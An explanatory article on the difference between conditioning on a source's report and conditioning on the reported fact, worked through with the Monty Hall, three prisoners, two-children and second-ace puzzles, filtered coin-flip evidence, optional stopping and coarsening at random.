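# Conditioning on a source's report versus conditioning on the reported fact

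## Why can being told a fact differ from the fact itself?

Most of what people know comes from sources that have some choice about what to pass on, such as witnesses, newspapers, companies and friends. Someone who hears a true statement from such a source learns both that it is true and that the source made it when it could have said something else or nothing. The second piece of information often makes no difference, but sometimes it completely changes the conclusion the listener should draw.

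A report is the event that a particular source said or showed something, and the reported fact is the proposition it conveys. The source's protocol, or reporting rule, determines what the source would say in each state of the world, and may involve chance. Two people can learn the same true fact from sources with different protocols and rightly end up with different beliefs.

### Some probability

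A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Conditioning is the standard way of getting from the prior to the posterior. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates conditioning with a fair die. The prior probability that the die lands on 1 is 1/6. Someone then learns that it landed on an odd number, which had probability 1/2. The posterior is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditioning eliminates 2, 4 and 6 and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

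Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chances for to the chances against. In *Inductive Logic and Science*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gives the example of a 1/5 probability of rain, which corresponds to odds of 1:4. Odds are convenient because you can update them on evidence by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds, which is one way of writing Bayes's theorem. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

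Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, gives an example in which either Alice or Betty is in the shower, with equal probability, and the person in the shower is singing. Alice always sings in the shower, and Betty sings there a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio for Alice is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and the probability that it is Alice is 4/5. If Betty took twice as many showers as Alice (an invented variation), the prior odds would be 1:2, the posterior odds 4:2, and the probability of Alice 2/3.

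Carnap held that a statement such as "the probability of rain is 1/5" is incomplete until the evidence it refers to is specified. In 1950 he added the requirement of total evidence, which is that a person who uses a probability to guide belief or betting should take it relative to all the relevant evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes this requirement as part of his methodology of induction. When a fact comes from a source, the total evidence includes the report.

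*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes an announcer who sees the throw of a die and names a set that contains the result, either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both sets contain it, and the announcer picks one at random. Suppose the announcer names {1, 2, 3, 4}. Simply ruling out 5 and 6 gives each remaining number a probability of 1/4. But a 1 or a 2 always leads to this announcement, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time, so the correct posteriors are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. The paper points out that 1/4 does not match the frequencies in a long run of throws.

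### Monty Hall and his hosts

The most famous case of this kind is the Monty Hall problem, which Steve Selvin posed in a journal in 1975 and Marilyn vos Savant popularized in her magazine column in 1990. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Should the contestant switch?

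Vos Savant advised switching doors. Most people think switching makes no difference, since two doors remain and the car was equally likely to be behind either. Thousands of readers wrote to her, and many professional mathematicians told her she was wrong. She asked mathematics classes around the country to play the game with pennies and paper cups, and, as Rosenthal recounts, they found that she was right.

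Her answer was right for a host who behaves in one particular way. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the puzzle, as printed in her column, does not specify whether the host had to open a door, whether he had to reveal a goat, how he chooses when both of the other doors hide goats, or whether he always offers the switch. They think it reasonable to make the usual assumptions that he always opens one of the other doors, reveals a goat and offers the switch, and that he chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

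If the car is behind door 1, that host could open either door 2 or door 3, so the chance that he opens door 3 is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If the car is behind door 3, he never opens that door. The three locations started out equally likely, so the posterior probabilities are in the proportion 1/2 : 1 : 0. Door 1 stays at 1/3, door 2 rises to 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

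Now suppose the host opens door 2 or door 3 at random, without regard to what is behind it, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. Fallis and Lewis call him Random Monty, and in Rosenthal's version he slips on a banana peel and knocks a door open. The chance that he opens door 3 and shows a goat is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and also 1/2 if it is behind door 2, so each of those doors now has probability 1/2. Door 1 has gone up from 1/3 because this host, unlike one who knows where the car is and always avoids it, could have exposed the car, but only if the contestant's first choice was wrong. Seeing a goat is therefore mild evidence that the first choice was right.

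A host might also open a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, hoping to lure the contestant away from the car. Fallis and Lewis call this host Mean Monty. If he opens a door, the car must be behind door 1, so switching always loses.

The table adds two hosts who know where the car is and always reveal a goat, but favour one door when they have a choice. In every row, the contestant has picked door 1 and seen a goat behind door 3.

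| The host's rule | Chance of this sight if the car is behind door 1 | Chance of this sight if the car is behind door 2 | Posterior for door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat; chooses fairly | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the first choice was right (and then chooses fairly) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reveals a goat; avoids door 2 if he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
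| Always reveals a goat; avoids door 3 if he can | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every case, the reported fact is that there is a goat behind door 3, but the correct posterior probability for door 1 ranges from 0 to 1.

One formula covers every host who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he has a choice. Each location has a prior of 1/3. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is q/3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3, because there he has no choice. Nothing else leads him to open door 3, so the total probability that he does so is (1 + q)/3. Dividing gives

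P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = (q/3) / ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q)

Staying wins with probability q/(1 + q), which is 1/3 for the fair host (q = 1/2), 1/2 when q = 1, and 0 when q = 0. Rosenthal derives the equivalent result that switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). Since q/(1 + q) never exceeds 1/2, switching never lowers the chance of winning against a host of this type, even for a contestant who does not know q. The problem is harder if the contestant does not know the host's rule at all.

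The formula also shows why a single report can be more informative than the game as a whole. The host who avoids door 2 whenever he can opens door 3 in two games out of three, and door 1 then has probability 1/2. In the remaining games he opens door 2, which he does only when the car is behind door 3, so door 1 then has probability 0. The average over all games is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which equals the prior. A contestant who always switches therefore wins two games in three, as against the fair host, but one who has just watched him open door 3 has an even chance whether they switch or stay.

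### Three prisoners

An older puzzle has the same structure as the game-show problem. In the version in statistician Glenn Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, know that one of them will die and the other two will go free. Art gives each of them a 1/3 probability of dying. The guard knows who will die but may not reveal Art's fate. Art persuades him to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

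If Art conditions on the fact that Carl will go free, he rules out Carl as the one who will die and puts his own chance of survival at 1/2. He would have reached the same number if the guard had named Bob. So merely asking would lower Art's chance of survival from 2/3 to 1/2, whatever the guard answered.

That cannot be right, because before the guard answers, Art's possible posteriors, each weighted by the chance of the answer that would produce it, must average to his prior. If both answers would move his probability in the same direction, his model has left something out. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* reverses the story, so that two prisoners will die and the jailer names one of them. The same mistaken reasoning then lowers the asker's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/2, whatever the jailer answers.

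To correct the mistake, Art should condition on the guard's naming Carl. The guard could not have named Carl if Carl were the one to die, and had to name him if Bob were. If Art were the one to die, the guard could have named either man, and Art supposes he would choose fairly. The likelihoods are therefore 0, 1 and 1/2, so Art's probability of dying stays at 1/3 and Bob's rises to 2/3. Art corresponds to door 1, the death sentence to the car, and naming a man who will go free to opening a door on a goat. If the guard would name Carl with probability q when Art is the one to die, Art's probability of dying is again q/(1 + q).

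Grünwald and Halpern use their version to show that a report can convey much more than the reported fact. Suppose the asker knows that the jailer never names prisoner c if he can avoid it, and the jailer names c. Then b must go free, since otherwise the jailer would have named b, so the asker is certain to die. If the asker had learned only that c will die, he would have had a one-half chance of dying.

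In a game of chance, the rules settle in advance what a player will learn and when. Shafer calls such rules a protocol for new information. He argues that, strictly speaking, conditioning on new information is legitimate only if the probability model includes a protocol that specifies the conditions under which each possible item of information would arrive. Someone who conditions on whatever information arrives, without a protocol, can run into paradoxes and perhaps be manipulated by whoever supplies the information.

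This standard is demanding because everyday information rarely comes with a protocol. Art may have no idea how the guard chooses between Bob and Carl, and Shafer accepts that Art then has no good Bayesian argument. But he softens the rule for ordinary life, where conditioning without a protocol can still persuade if there was no systematic bias in the choice of what to pass on. The guard's report doesn't meet this condition, because Art remains among those who may die whichever name the guard gives. Shafer admits that he can't state the condition much more exactly without describing a random mechanism for choosing the information, which would amount to supplying the missing protocol.

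### Naive and sophisticated conditioning

Grünwald and Halpern call the two ways of reasoning naive and sophisticated conditioning. Naive conditioning means updating on the reported fact alone, in a model that contains only the possible states of the world. In the Monty Hall problem, these states are the three doors the car could be behind. Sophisticated conditioning means updating on the report, in a model that also includes what the source would say in each state.

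With the fair host, the larger model has four entries:

- car behind door 1, host opens door 2: probability 1/6
- car behind door 1, host opens door 3: probability 1/6
- car behind door 2, host opens door 3: probability 1/3
- car behind door 3, host opens door 2: probability 1/3

The contestant sees door 3 open and strikes out the two entries in which the host opens door 2. The remaining entries have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The same procedure failed in the small model only because that model's list of possibilities was too coarse to represent the host's behaviour.

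The problem also does not depend on how probability is interpreted. Grünwald and Halpern observe that a contestant could treat the probabilities as personal degrees of belief about the host, or could estimate them by counting outcomes over many weeks of the programme. Naive conditioning gives the same wrong answer in both cases.

The larger model is harder to build, because someone has to know, or guess, how the source would behave in situations that did not arise. Sometimes it is not even clear what else the source could have said, and a person may realise that they need a model of the source only after hearing from it. The model can also be very large. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, recording which of 100 people have a disease already takes 2^100 possible worlds, before anyone lists what a source might say about them. The small model is therefore preferable whenever it is safe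 to use, and statisticians call the exact condition for that coarsening at random.

### Right answers from bad arguments

Nearly all mathematicians and philosophers now agree that the contestant should switch, but Fallis and Lewis argue that many of them explain it badly. They cite more than two dozen books, articles, websites and videos whose arguments reach the right answer by steps that fail if the host's behavior or the prior changes.

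A contestant can learn something about their own door even if the host may not open it. Random Monty may not open the contestant's door, door 1, yet in his game its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One popular argument is therefore invalid when it infers from this restriction alone that the contestant learns nothing about door 1, so that door 1 stays at 1/3 and door 2 gets the remaining 2/3. Fallis and Lewis give an everyday parallel. Someone's keys are in their pockets, in their backpack or out in the car, and they are too tired to search the car. If the pockets turn out to be empty, the car becomes more likely, even though it was never going to be searched.

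A stronger version of the argument assumes the contestant knows in advance that the host will reveal a goat. This rules out Random Monty, but the argument still fails for a lazy host who opens door 2 only when he has to. The contestant knows a goat is coming but not which door the host will open, and this host's choice of door is informative about where the car is.

Another common argument for switching is that it wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which happens in two games out of three. This is a sound reason to switch for anyone who has to decide before a door opens. But the puzzle is about what to do after seeing door 3 open, and the lazy host example again shows that the two questions can have different answers. Playing hundreds of rounds, as vos Savant's classes did, has the same problem, because counting wins over all rounds measures how well always switching does. To solve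 the puzzle this way, the players would have to count only the rounds in which the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3, or explain why the restriction makes no difference.

Fallis and Lewis also vary the prior, putting the car behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 and keeping the usual fair host. He is twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as he is if it is behind door 1. But door 1 started out two and a half times as probable as door 2, so after he opens door 3 the posterior odds are 5:4 in favour of door 1, a probability of 5/9. The contestant should therefore keep door 1, although all the popular arguments are for switching.

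This criticism may be too harsh on explanations meant only for the standard puzzle, whose writers may have taken the host's fairness for granted and left out a step. Fallis and Lewis reply that the missing step is most of the argument, and that readers who need the short version are unlikely to supply it. The reply is convincing for the claim that door 1 "stays at 1/3", because that gap seems hard to fill without the full calculation. It is weaker for the argument from winning two games in three, which Fallis and Lewis themselves repair by appealing to symmetry. If the car is equally likely to be behind either unpicked door and the host chooses fairly between them, the same advice must hold whichever one he opens. They also claim that people carry the bad reasoning over into other problems, but they support this with plausible everyday cases, not a study of learners. Still, the mistake is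 clearly easy to make. Rosenthal called the argument from foreknowledge "shaky" in 2008, but Fallis and Lewis found that he used it without reservation a year later.

Their remedy is to ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. If the hypotheses started out equally probable, the one that makes the evidence most likely is now the most probable. Every calculation above gets exact figures by multiplying each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescaling the results to add to 1.

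The same question applies when nobody is running a game. Rosenthal imagines new neighbours with two children. The four possible combinations of sexes for the older and younger child are equally likely. Someone glimpses one of the children through a window and sees a girl. The chance of glimpsing a girl is 1 if both children are girls, 1/2 for each of the two mixed combinations and 0 if both are boys, so the probability that the other child is also a girl is 1/2. If the neighbours had instead truthfully answered yes when asked whether they had at least one girl, all three combinations that include a girl would have led to that answer. The probability of two girls would then be 1/3, even though the observer knows in both cases that the family has at least one girl.

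## How does the reporting rule enter the calculation?

You can learn that the neighbours have at least one girl by glimpsing one through a window or by asking them directly and getting a truthful yes. These two observations support different conclusions because they would have occurred with different frequencies in other families. We can isolate and measure this difference by splitting the probability of a report into two parts.

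Let H be a hypothesis, X a fact that bears on it, and R the report of X by a particular source. Assume for now that the source never reports X unless X is true. For the report to occur, X must hold and the source must then report it, so

P(R | H) = P(X | H) × P(R | X and H)

The same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by P(R | H) / P(R | not-H), which gives

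posterior odds = prior odds × [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(R | X and H) / P(R | X and not-H)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the reported fact, and naive conditioning uses only this ratio. The second bracket, the reporting factor, compares how likely the source is to report X when X and H are both true with how likely it is to do so when X is true and H is false.

In the Monty Hall problem, let H be the hypothesis that the car is behind door 1. The fact that door 3 hides a goat changes the odds on H from 1:2 to 1:1, and multiplying by the fair host's reporting factor of 1/2 returns them to 1:2. The q in the earlier formula q/(1 + q) is the host's reporting factor.

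The calculation needs separate symbols for the fact and the report. *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl did this for a version of the three prisoners problem in which only one man goes free. If that man is A, then B will certainly not go free, but the guard may name C instead. If one symbol stands for both the fact about B and the guard's report of it, the calculation uses a probability of 1 when it should use 1/2.

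### When the factor changes the answer

The naive answer is correct when the reporting factor is 1. Even a source who mentions a fact only one time in a hundred has a factor of 1 if that rate is the same whether H is true or false, because the two rates cancel.

Suppose X favours H. A factor above 1 makes the report stronger evidence for H than X alone, and a factor below 1 makes it weaker. If the factor equals 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of X, the report leaves the odds unchanged. If the factor is smaller than that, the report counts against H, even though the report is true and X favours H.

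The reporting rule explains how faint praise can count against a student. Suppose a teacher's letter about a student dwells on punctuality, and that 90% of strong students and 60% of weak ones are punctual. Punctuality then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the student being strong. But the teacher usually has better things to write about strong students, so suppose she dwells on punctuality for 5% of the punctual strong students and 40% of the punctual weak ones, a reporting factor of 1/8. The letter's overall likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1/8 = 3/16. A reader who began at even odds should now give the student a probability of 3/19, or about 0.16, of being strong.

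### Sources that lie or make mistakes

Grünwald and Halpern assume accurate reports throughout their analysis. If a source can also report X when X is false, the probability of the report has a second part:

P(R | H) = P(X | H) × P(R | X and H) + P(not-X | H) × P(R | not-X and H)

The corresponding expression for not-H goes underneath, and the ratio of the two multiplies the prior odds.

In the simplest case, the source's behaviour depends only on whether X is true. It reports X with probability a when X is true and b when X is false. If b is 0, a cancels in Bayes' rule, and conditioning on the report gives the same result as conditioning on X. If a and b are equal, the report doesn't change the probability of X. If b is larger than a, the report should make the listener think X is less likely.

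Even a small b can greatly weaken a report as evidence when the fact is rare. Suppose X has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if H is true and 1 in 100,000 if H is false. Learning X directly would multiply the odds of H by 100. Now suppose a source always reports X when it is true and, when it is false, reports it one time in 1,000. Its report multiplies the odds by only about 2, because false alarms make up about half of its reports if H is true and most of them if H is false. Unreliability limits how strongly a report can support H, while reticence that is unrelated to H does not weaken the report.

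### Three heads out of ten

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives a cleaner test case. A coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and the two possibilities start out equally probable. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

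Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so three particular heads have a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the speaker decided before flipping to announce the results of flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they were, the reporting factor is 1, so the odds become 8:1 and the probability of a heads bias is 8/9.

A speaker who names every head also reveals that the other seven flips were tails. Given the three heads, seven tails have probability (1/3)^7 if the coin favours heads and (2/3)^7 if it favours tails. The reporting factor is therefore 1/128, and the odds that the coin favours heads are 8/128, or 1:16. That is a probability of 1/17, so the announcement is strong evidence for a bias towards tails even though it mentions only heads.

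Suppose that the speaker names three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three. Each of the 120 possible sets of three flips out of ten is then equally likely to be named, so the particular numbers 4, 6 and 9 carry no information about the bias. The listener learns only that there were at least three heads, which has a probability of about 0.997 if the coin favours heads and 0.701 if it favours tails. The ratio is about 1.42, which gives a probability of 0.59 that the coin favours heads.

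The reporting factor is 1.42/8, or about 0.18. It is low because a coin that favours heads tends to produce more of them, which gives the speaker more sets of three to choose from. Five heads allow 10 such sets, and eight allow 56. Given that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads, the chance that the speaker would pick exactly those three is about 2.8% for the heads-biased coin and 15.8% for the tails-biased one.

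| The speaker's rule | Reporting factor | Posterior odds for a heads bias | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 1 | 8:1 | 8/9 |
| Names every head | 1/128 | 1:16 | 1/17 |
| Names three heads at random, if there are three | about 0.18 | about 1.42:1 | about 0.59 |
| Names these three only if all ten flips were heads | 128 | 1,024:1 | 1,024/1,025 |

The last row shows an invented rule at the opposite extreme. If the speaker knows only the flips, not the bias, the factor must lie between 1/128 and 128, because seven unreported flips can't favour either hypothesis by more than that. "Almost anything" therefore means anything from 1/17 to 1,024/1,025. These limits don't apply if the speaker knows the bias, since the speaker could then, for instance, announce heads only when the coin favours tails.

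### Two children

Martin Gardner gave readers of *Scientific American* a version of the two-children puzzle in 1959. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Gardner first answered 1/3, but later accepted that the question was ambiguous because he had not specified how anyone learned that at least one child was a boy.

Let H be the hypothesis that both children are boys, with prior odds of 1:3. Every family with two boys has at least one boy, and so do two of the three other equally likely kinds of family. The fact that at least one child is a boy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3/2, which raises the odds of H to 1:2. So the probability of H is 1/3 if the reporting factor is 1.

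LibreTexts' *Paradoxes*, adapted from a textbook by Charles Grinstead and Laurie Snell, uses a different scenario, which comes from the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk. Someone meets Mr Smith out walking with a boy, whom he introduces as his son. A father of two boys must have a boy with him, but a father of a boy and a girl might have brought the girl. If he is equally likely to bring either, the reporting factor is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. This raises the odds of two boys from 1:2 to 1:1, so the probability is 1/2. In general, if a father of one boy and one girl brings the boy with probability r, the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 2r). This is 1/3 if such fathers always bring their sons and 1 if they never do.

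LibreTexts remarks that it is hard to think of reasonable situations in which 1/3 is correct. In one attempt, a shopkeeper with two beagle puppies phones the man bathing them and asks whether at least one is male. He says yes. If he answers truthfully, this gives 1/3, as the neighbours' yes did.

Marilyn vos Savant supported the answer of 1/3 by surveying readers who had exactly two children, at least one of them a boy. Of almost 18,000 who replied, 35.9% had two boys. But she invited every such family to reply, which amounts to a reporting rule with a factor of 1. Neufeld and Finnestad similarly object that her sampling method matched the assumptions behind the answer. The survey can't show what someone should conclude from meeting a boy in the street.

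A variant of the problem adds that one of the boys was born on a Tuesday. Two children have 196 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday. Of these, 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday, and 13 of the 27 have two boys. So if a parent answers yes to "Do you have a son who was born on a Tuesday?", the probability of two boys is 13/27, nearly 1/2. This looks absurd, because every boy was born on some day and the calculation is the same for all seven. It seems that anyone who knows there is a boy could consider each day in turn and get 13/27 without asking.

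That argument fails because the seven cases overlap. A family with a Monday boy and a Tuesday boy would say yes to a question about either day, so the argument counts most families with two boys twice. The cases don't overlap if a parent who has already confirmed having a boy then volunteers the birth weekday of one son, chosen at random if there are two. Tuesday then has a 1/7 chance of being named whether the family has one boy or two, so the probability of two boys stays at 1/3. If someone instead meets one of the two children at random and learns that he is a boy born on a Tuesday, the probability of two boys is 1/2, as it is for any boy met that way.

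### The second ace

An older card puzzle has the same trap. LibreTexts dates it to 1936 and reports an attribution to the mathematician J. H. C. Whitehead. Shafer's version uses only four cards, the aces and twos of hearts and spades, and a dealer gives two of them to a colleague. One of the six possible hands has both aces. If the colleague answers yes to "Do you have an ace?", five hands remain and the probability of two aces is 1/5. If the colleague answers yes to "Do you have the ace of hearts?", three hands remain and the probability is 1/3.

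Suppose the colleague says yes to the first question and then volunteers, "In fact, I have the ace of hearts." After the yes, the odds of two aces were 1:4. The hand with both aces always contains the ace of hearts, and two of the other four hands do, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Naive conditioning moves the odds to 1:2, or a probability of 1/3. But a colleague with both aces could have named the ace of spades instead. If the colleague chose between them at random, the reporting factor is 1/2, which returns the odds to 1:4 and the probability to 1/5.

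The factor is below 1 here because a colleague with two aces can choose which one to mention. It was above 1 in the walk with Mr Smith because a father of two boys cannot appear with a girl.

The random choice is an assumption. A colleague who always names hearts when possible has a factor of 1, which gives an answer of 1/3. A colleague who always names spades when possible has a factor of 0, so hearing "hearts" rules out two aces. Shafer adds that the colleague smiles while volunteering the card, and uses the case to argue that a protocol has to cover unrequested information as well as answers. A dealer who planned only for yes-or-no answers has no probabilities for the remark or the smile.

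The result does not depend on the deck being so small. LibreTexts also poses the puzzle with a deck of four aces and four kings. Of the 28 possible two-card hands, 22 contain an ace and 6 of those contain two, so a player with at least one ace has a second with probability 3/11. If the player answers yes to "Do you have the ace of hearts?", the probability rises to 3/7. If the player is instead asked to name an ace they hold and says "hearts" without favouring any suit, the probability remains 3/11.

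Bridge players use the same reasoning and call it restricted choice. Suppose a declarer is missing the king, queen, three and two of spades. West has followed with both low cards, and East has won a trick with the king. East may have started with the king alone or with the king and queen. Before play, those holdings have probabilities of about 6.2% and 6.8%, and both include the king, so knowing that East held it does not help tell them apart. But East had to play the king if it was alone, and could have played the queen if he had both. If he would have chosen between them at random, the chance that the king was alone is about 65%, so the declarer should assume that West has the queen.

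### Stopping when the results look good

Scientists also make choices that affect what their readers see. In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky describes two medical researchers who tested the same treatment. One planned to stop after 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stopped at 100 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky argues that both results should have the same effect on belief, because a researcher's private intentions don't affect how likely a given state of nature was to produce the data.

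Deciding when to stop by looking at the data is called optional stopping. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, show why it isn't biased reporting, although it can look like it. Suppose a researcher uses a rule based on the data so far to decide whether to stop. Given the data, the probability that she stops at that point is 1 under both hypotheses. If she then reports everything, the reporting factor is 1/1. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) offers the intuition that a stopping rule can make some results especially likely to appear, but does so under both hypotheses, so the ratio doesn't change.

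Standard significance tests, by contrast, use a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the default hypothesis is true. Because the p-value counts results that did not occur, it depends on when the researcher would have stopped. *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr... oops*, a forum post whose writer set out to refute Yudkowsky on this point but ended up agreeing with him, gives the example of a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. If the experimenter had planned six flips, the p-value for a fair coin is 14/64, or 0.22. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, it is 1/32, or 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The likelihood ratio between Yudkowsky's two biased coins is 16 in favour of the heads-biased one under either plan.

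Many statisticians have found this hard to accept. According to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), L. J. Savage, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, thought the idea scandalously wrong when he heard it in 1952 and later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

A researcher who keeps collecting data until the evidence favours her view can succeed with p-values, since a test repeated on growing data will eventually cross 0.05 even if the default hypothesis is true. With likelihood ratios she will usually fail. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that if the default hypothesis is a single, fully specified one and is true, the chance that the ratio against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. Suppose she flips one of Yudkowsky's coins until heads lead tails by three, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. She is certain to reach that lead eventually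 if the coin favours heads, but has only a 1/8 chance of ever reaching it if the coin favours tails. Her success is therefore eight times as probable under the heads bias, which matches the likelihood ratio.

The result holds only if the decision to stop does not draw on information about the hypothesis that the reader lacks. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) follows the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in calling rules that meet this kind of condition non-informative. A researcher who stops early because an unpublished trial has convinced her that the drug works uses an informative rule. Her decision to stop is itself evidence, so the reporting factor is no longer 1.

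The prior must not depend on the stopping rule either. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that some "objective" priors, which statisticians construct from a formula instead of their own beliefs, vary with the design of the experiment, so different designs give different conclusions from the same data. Hendriksen and colleagues also warn that the limit on misleading results holds only on average when the default hypothesis covers many possible values. They think researchers should want a stronger guarantee for a clinical trial that decides whether a drug reaches the market.

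A critic in the discussion of *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr... oops* also objects that a researcher may choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100. The likelihood ratio for a bias of exactly 60% against a fair coin is about 7.5. But someone who had thought every bias from 0 to 100% equally plausible would get about 0.9, slightly in favour of fairness, because most of those biases predict the data badly. A prior over the alternatives protects against this problem, but a likelihood ratio published on its own does not.

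Selective reporting is different because it removes data. Suppose a researcher flips one of Yudkowsky's coins in batches of three until a batch comes up all heads, then reports only that batch. She will succeed eventually whichever way the coin is biased. The three heads have a likelihood ratio of 8, but the report has a ratio of 1, so a reader who knows her rule should ignore it. If she had reported every batch, the reader could have used all the flips and ignored her reason for stopping.

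However, a report can still be good evidence when the reporter would have hidden a failure. If she had allowed herself a single batch, and would have kept quiet unless it was all heads, her report would keep its full ratio of 8, because all heads has a probability of 8/27 with the heads-biased coin and 1/27 with the other. Silence would have been informative too. Her report loses its value as evidence in the repeated version because she could try again out of sight with the same coin.

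This helps with a dispute among statisticians about quantities that researchers choose after seeing their results. As Senn (2008) recounts, Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity in advance or in light of the data, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) accepts this when the unknown quantity is drawn afresh from the prior for each case, but argues for a correction when the quantity is a fixed constant. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes the Bayesian literature as less clear than its rivals on how to handle such choices.

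In the coin example, both positions can be right, depending on what the researcher does after a failed batch. If she picks a new coin at random each time, the coin that finally gives three heads has probability 8/9 of favouring heads, and no correction is needed. If she keeps flipping the same coin and shows only the successful batch, that probability is 1/2.

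## When may a report be treated as the bare fact?

Anyone who knows in advance that a source's reporting factor is 1 can ignore the source and update on the fact. Coarsening at random (CAR) is the condition under which this works for every hypothesis. Grünwald and Halpern (2003) conclude that CAR holds rather rarely.

### Worlds, reports and runs

In their model, a world is one complete answer to the question at hand, such as the number a die shows. A report is the set of worlds in which what the source conveys is true. An announcer who says "even" reports {2, 4, 6}. A source can also report without words. A host who opens door 3 to reveal a goat in effect reports that the car is behind door 1 or door 2.

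A run pairs the actual world with the report the source makes in it. The naive space is the list of worlds, and the sophisticated space is the list of runs. The four entries in the larger model of the Monty Hall problem were runs. Grünwald and Halpern assume that there are finitely many worlds, that the world stays the same, and that the source makes one accurate report. A 5 paired with the report "even" is therefore not a run.

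The term "coarsening" refers to the way a report replaces the exact world with a set that contains it. Let U be such a set, and let R be the event that the source reports U. The following statements are equivalent, where w and w′ stand for any worlds in U with positive prior probability:

- P(w | R) = P(w | U), so naive and sophisticated conditioning agree.
- Given that U is true, whether the source reports it is independent of which world in U is the actual one.
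- P(R | w) = P(R | U).
- P(R | w) = P(R | w′).

The proof that equal report probabilities make naive conditioning correct takes only a few lines. Suppose the source reports U with the same probability a in every world in U. It never reports U in any other world, so P(R) = a × P(U). By Bayes's theorem,

P(w | R) = a × P(w) / (a × P(U)) = P(w) / P(U) = P(w | U)

The size of a doesn't matter because it cancels. Conversely, if P(w | R) equals P(w | U), then P(R | w) equals P(R) / P(U), which is the same for every world in U.

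When the condition fails, naive conditioning can still give the right answer to some questions. In the earlier example, the announcer names either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. After he names {1, 2, 3, 4}, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is 2/3, but naive conditioning gives 1/2. Both calculations give 1/2 for the probability of an even number, because 1 and 2 remain equally probable, and so do 3 and 4. Small violations of the condition also cause only small errors. If the probability of a report varies by at most 10% between the worlds compatible with it, naive conditioning misstates the odds of any hypothesis by at most 10%.

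Naive conditioning on a single report requires the condition to hold only for that report, but, as Jaeger (2005) points out in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, using it as a general policy requires the condition to hold for every report the source might make. If the Monty Hall host avoids opening door 2 whenever he can, naive conditioning gives the right answer when he opens door 3 but not when he opens door 2, since the car is then certainly behind door 3. When Grünwald and Halpern say that CAR holds, they mean that it holds for every possible report.

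### Reports that cannot both be true

CAR always holds if the possible reports are mutually exclusive, as when an announcer may say only "odd" or "even". Only one report is then true in each world, and an accurate source has to make that report, so each report has probability 1 in every world where it is true. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if any two possible reports overlap, some reporting rule violates CAR.

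The guarantee depends on the source having to speak. Silence is compatible with every world, so in this model it counts as a report that overlaps with all the others. If someone announces a die roll as "odd" or "even" but stays silent when it is a six, "even" implies that the roll was a 2 or a 4.

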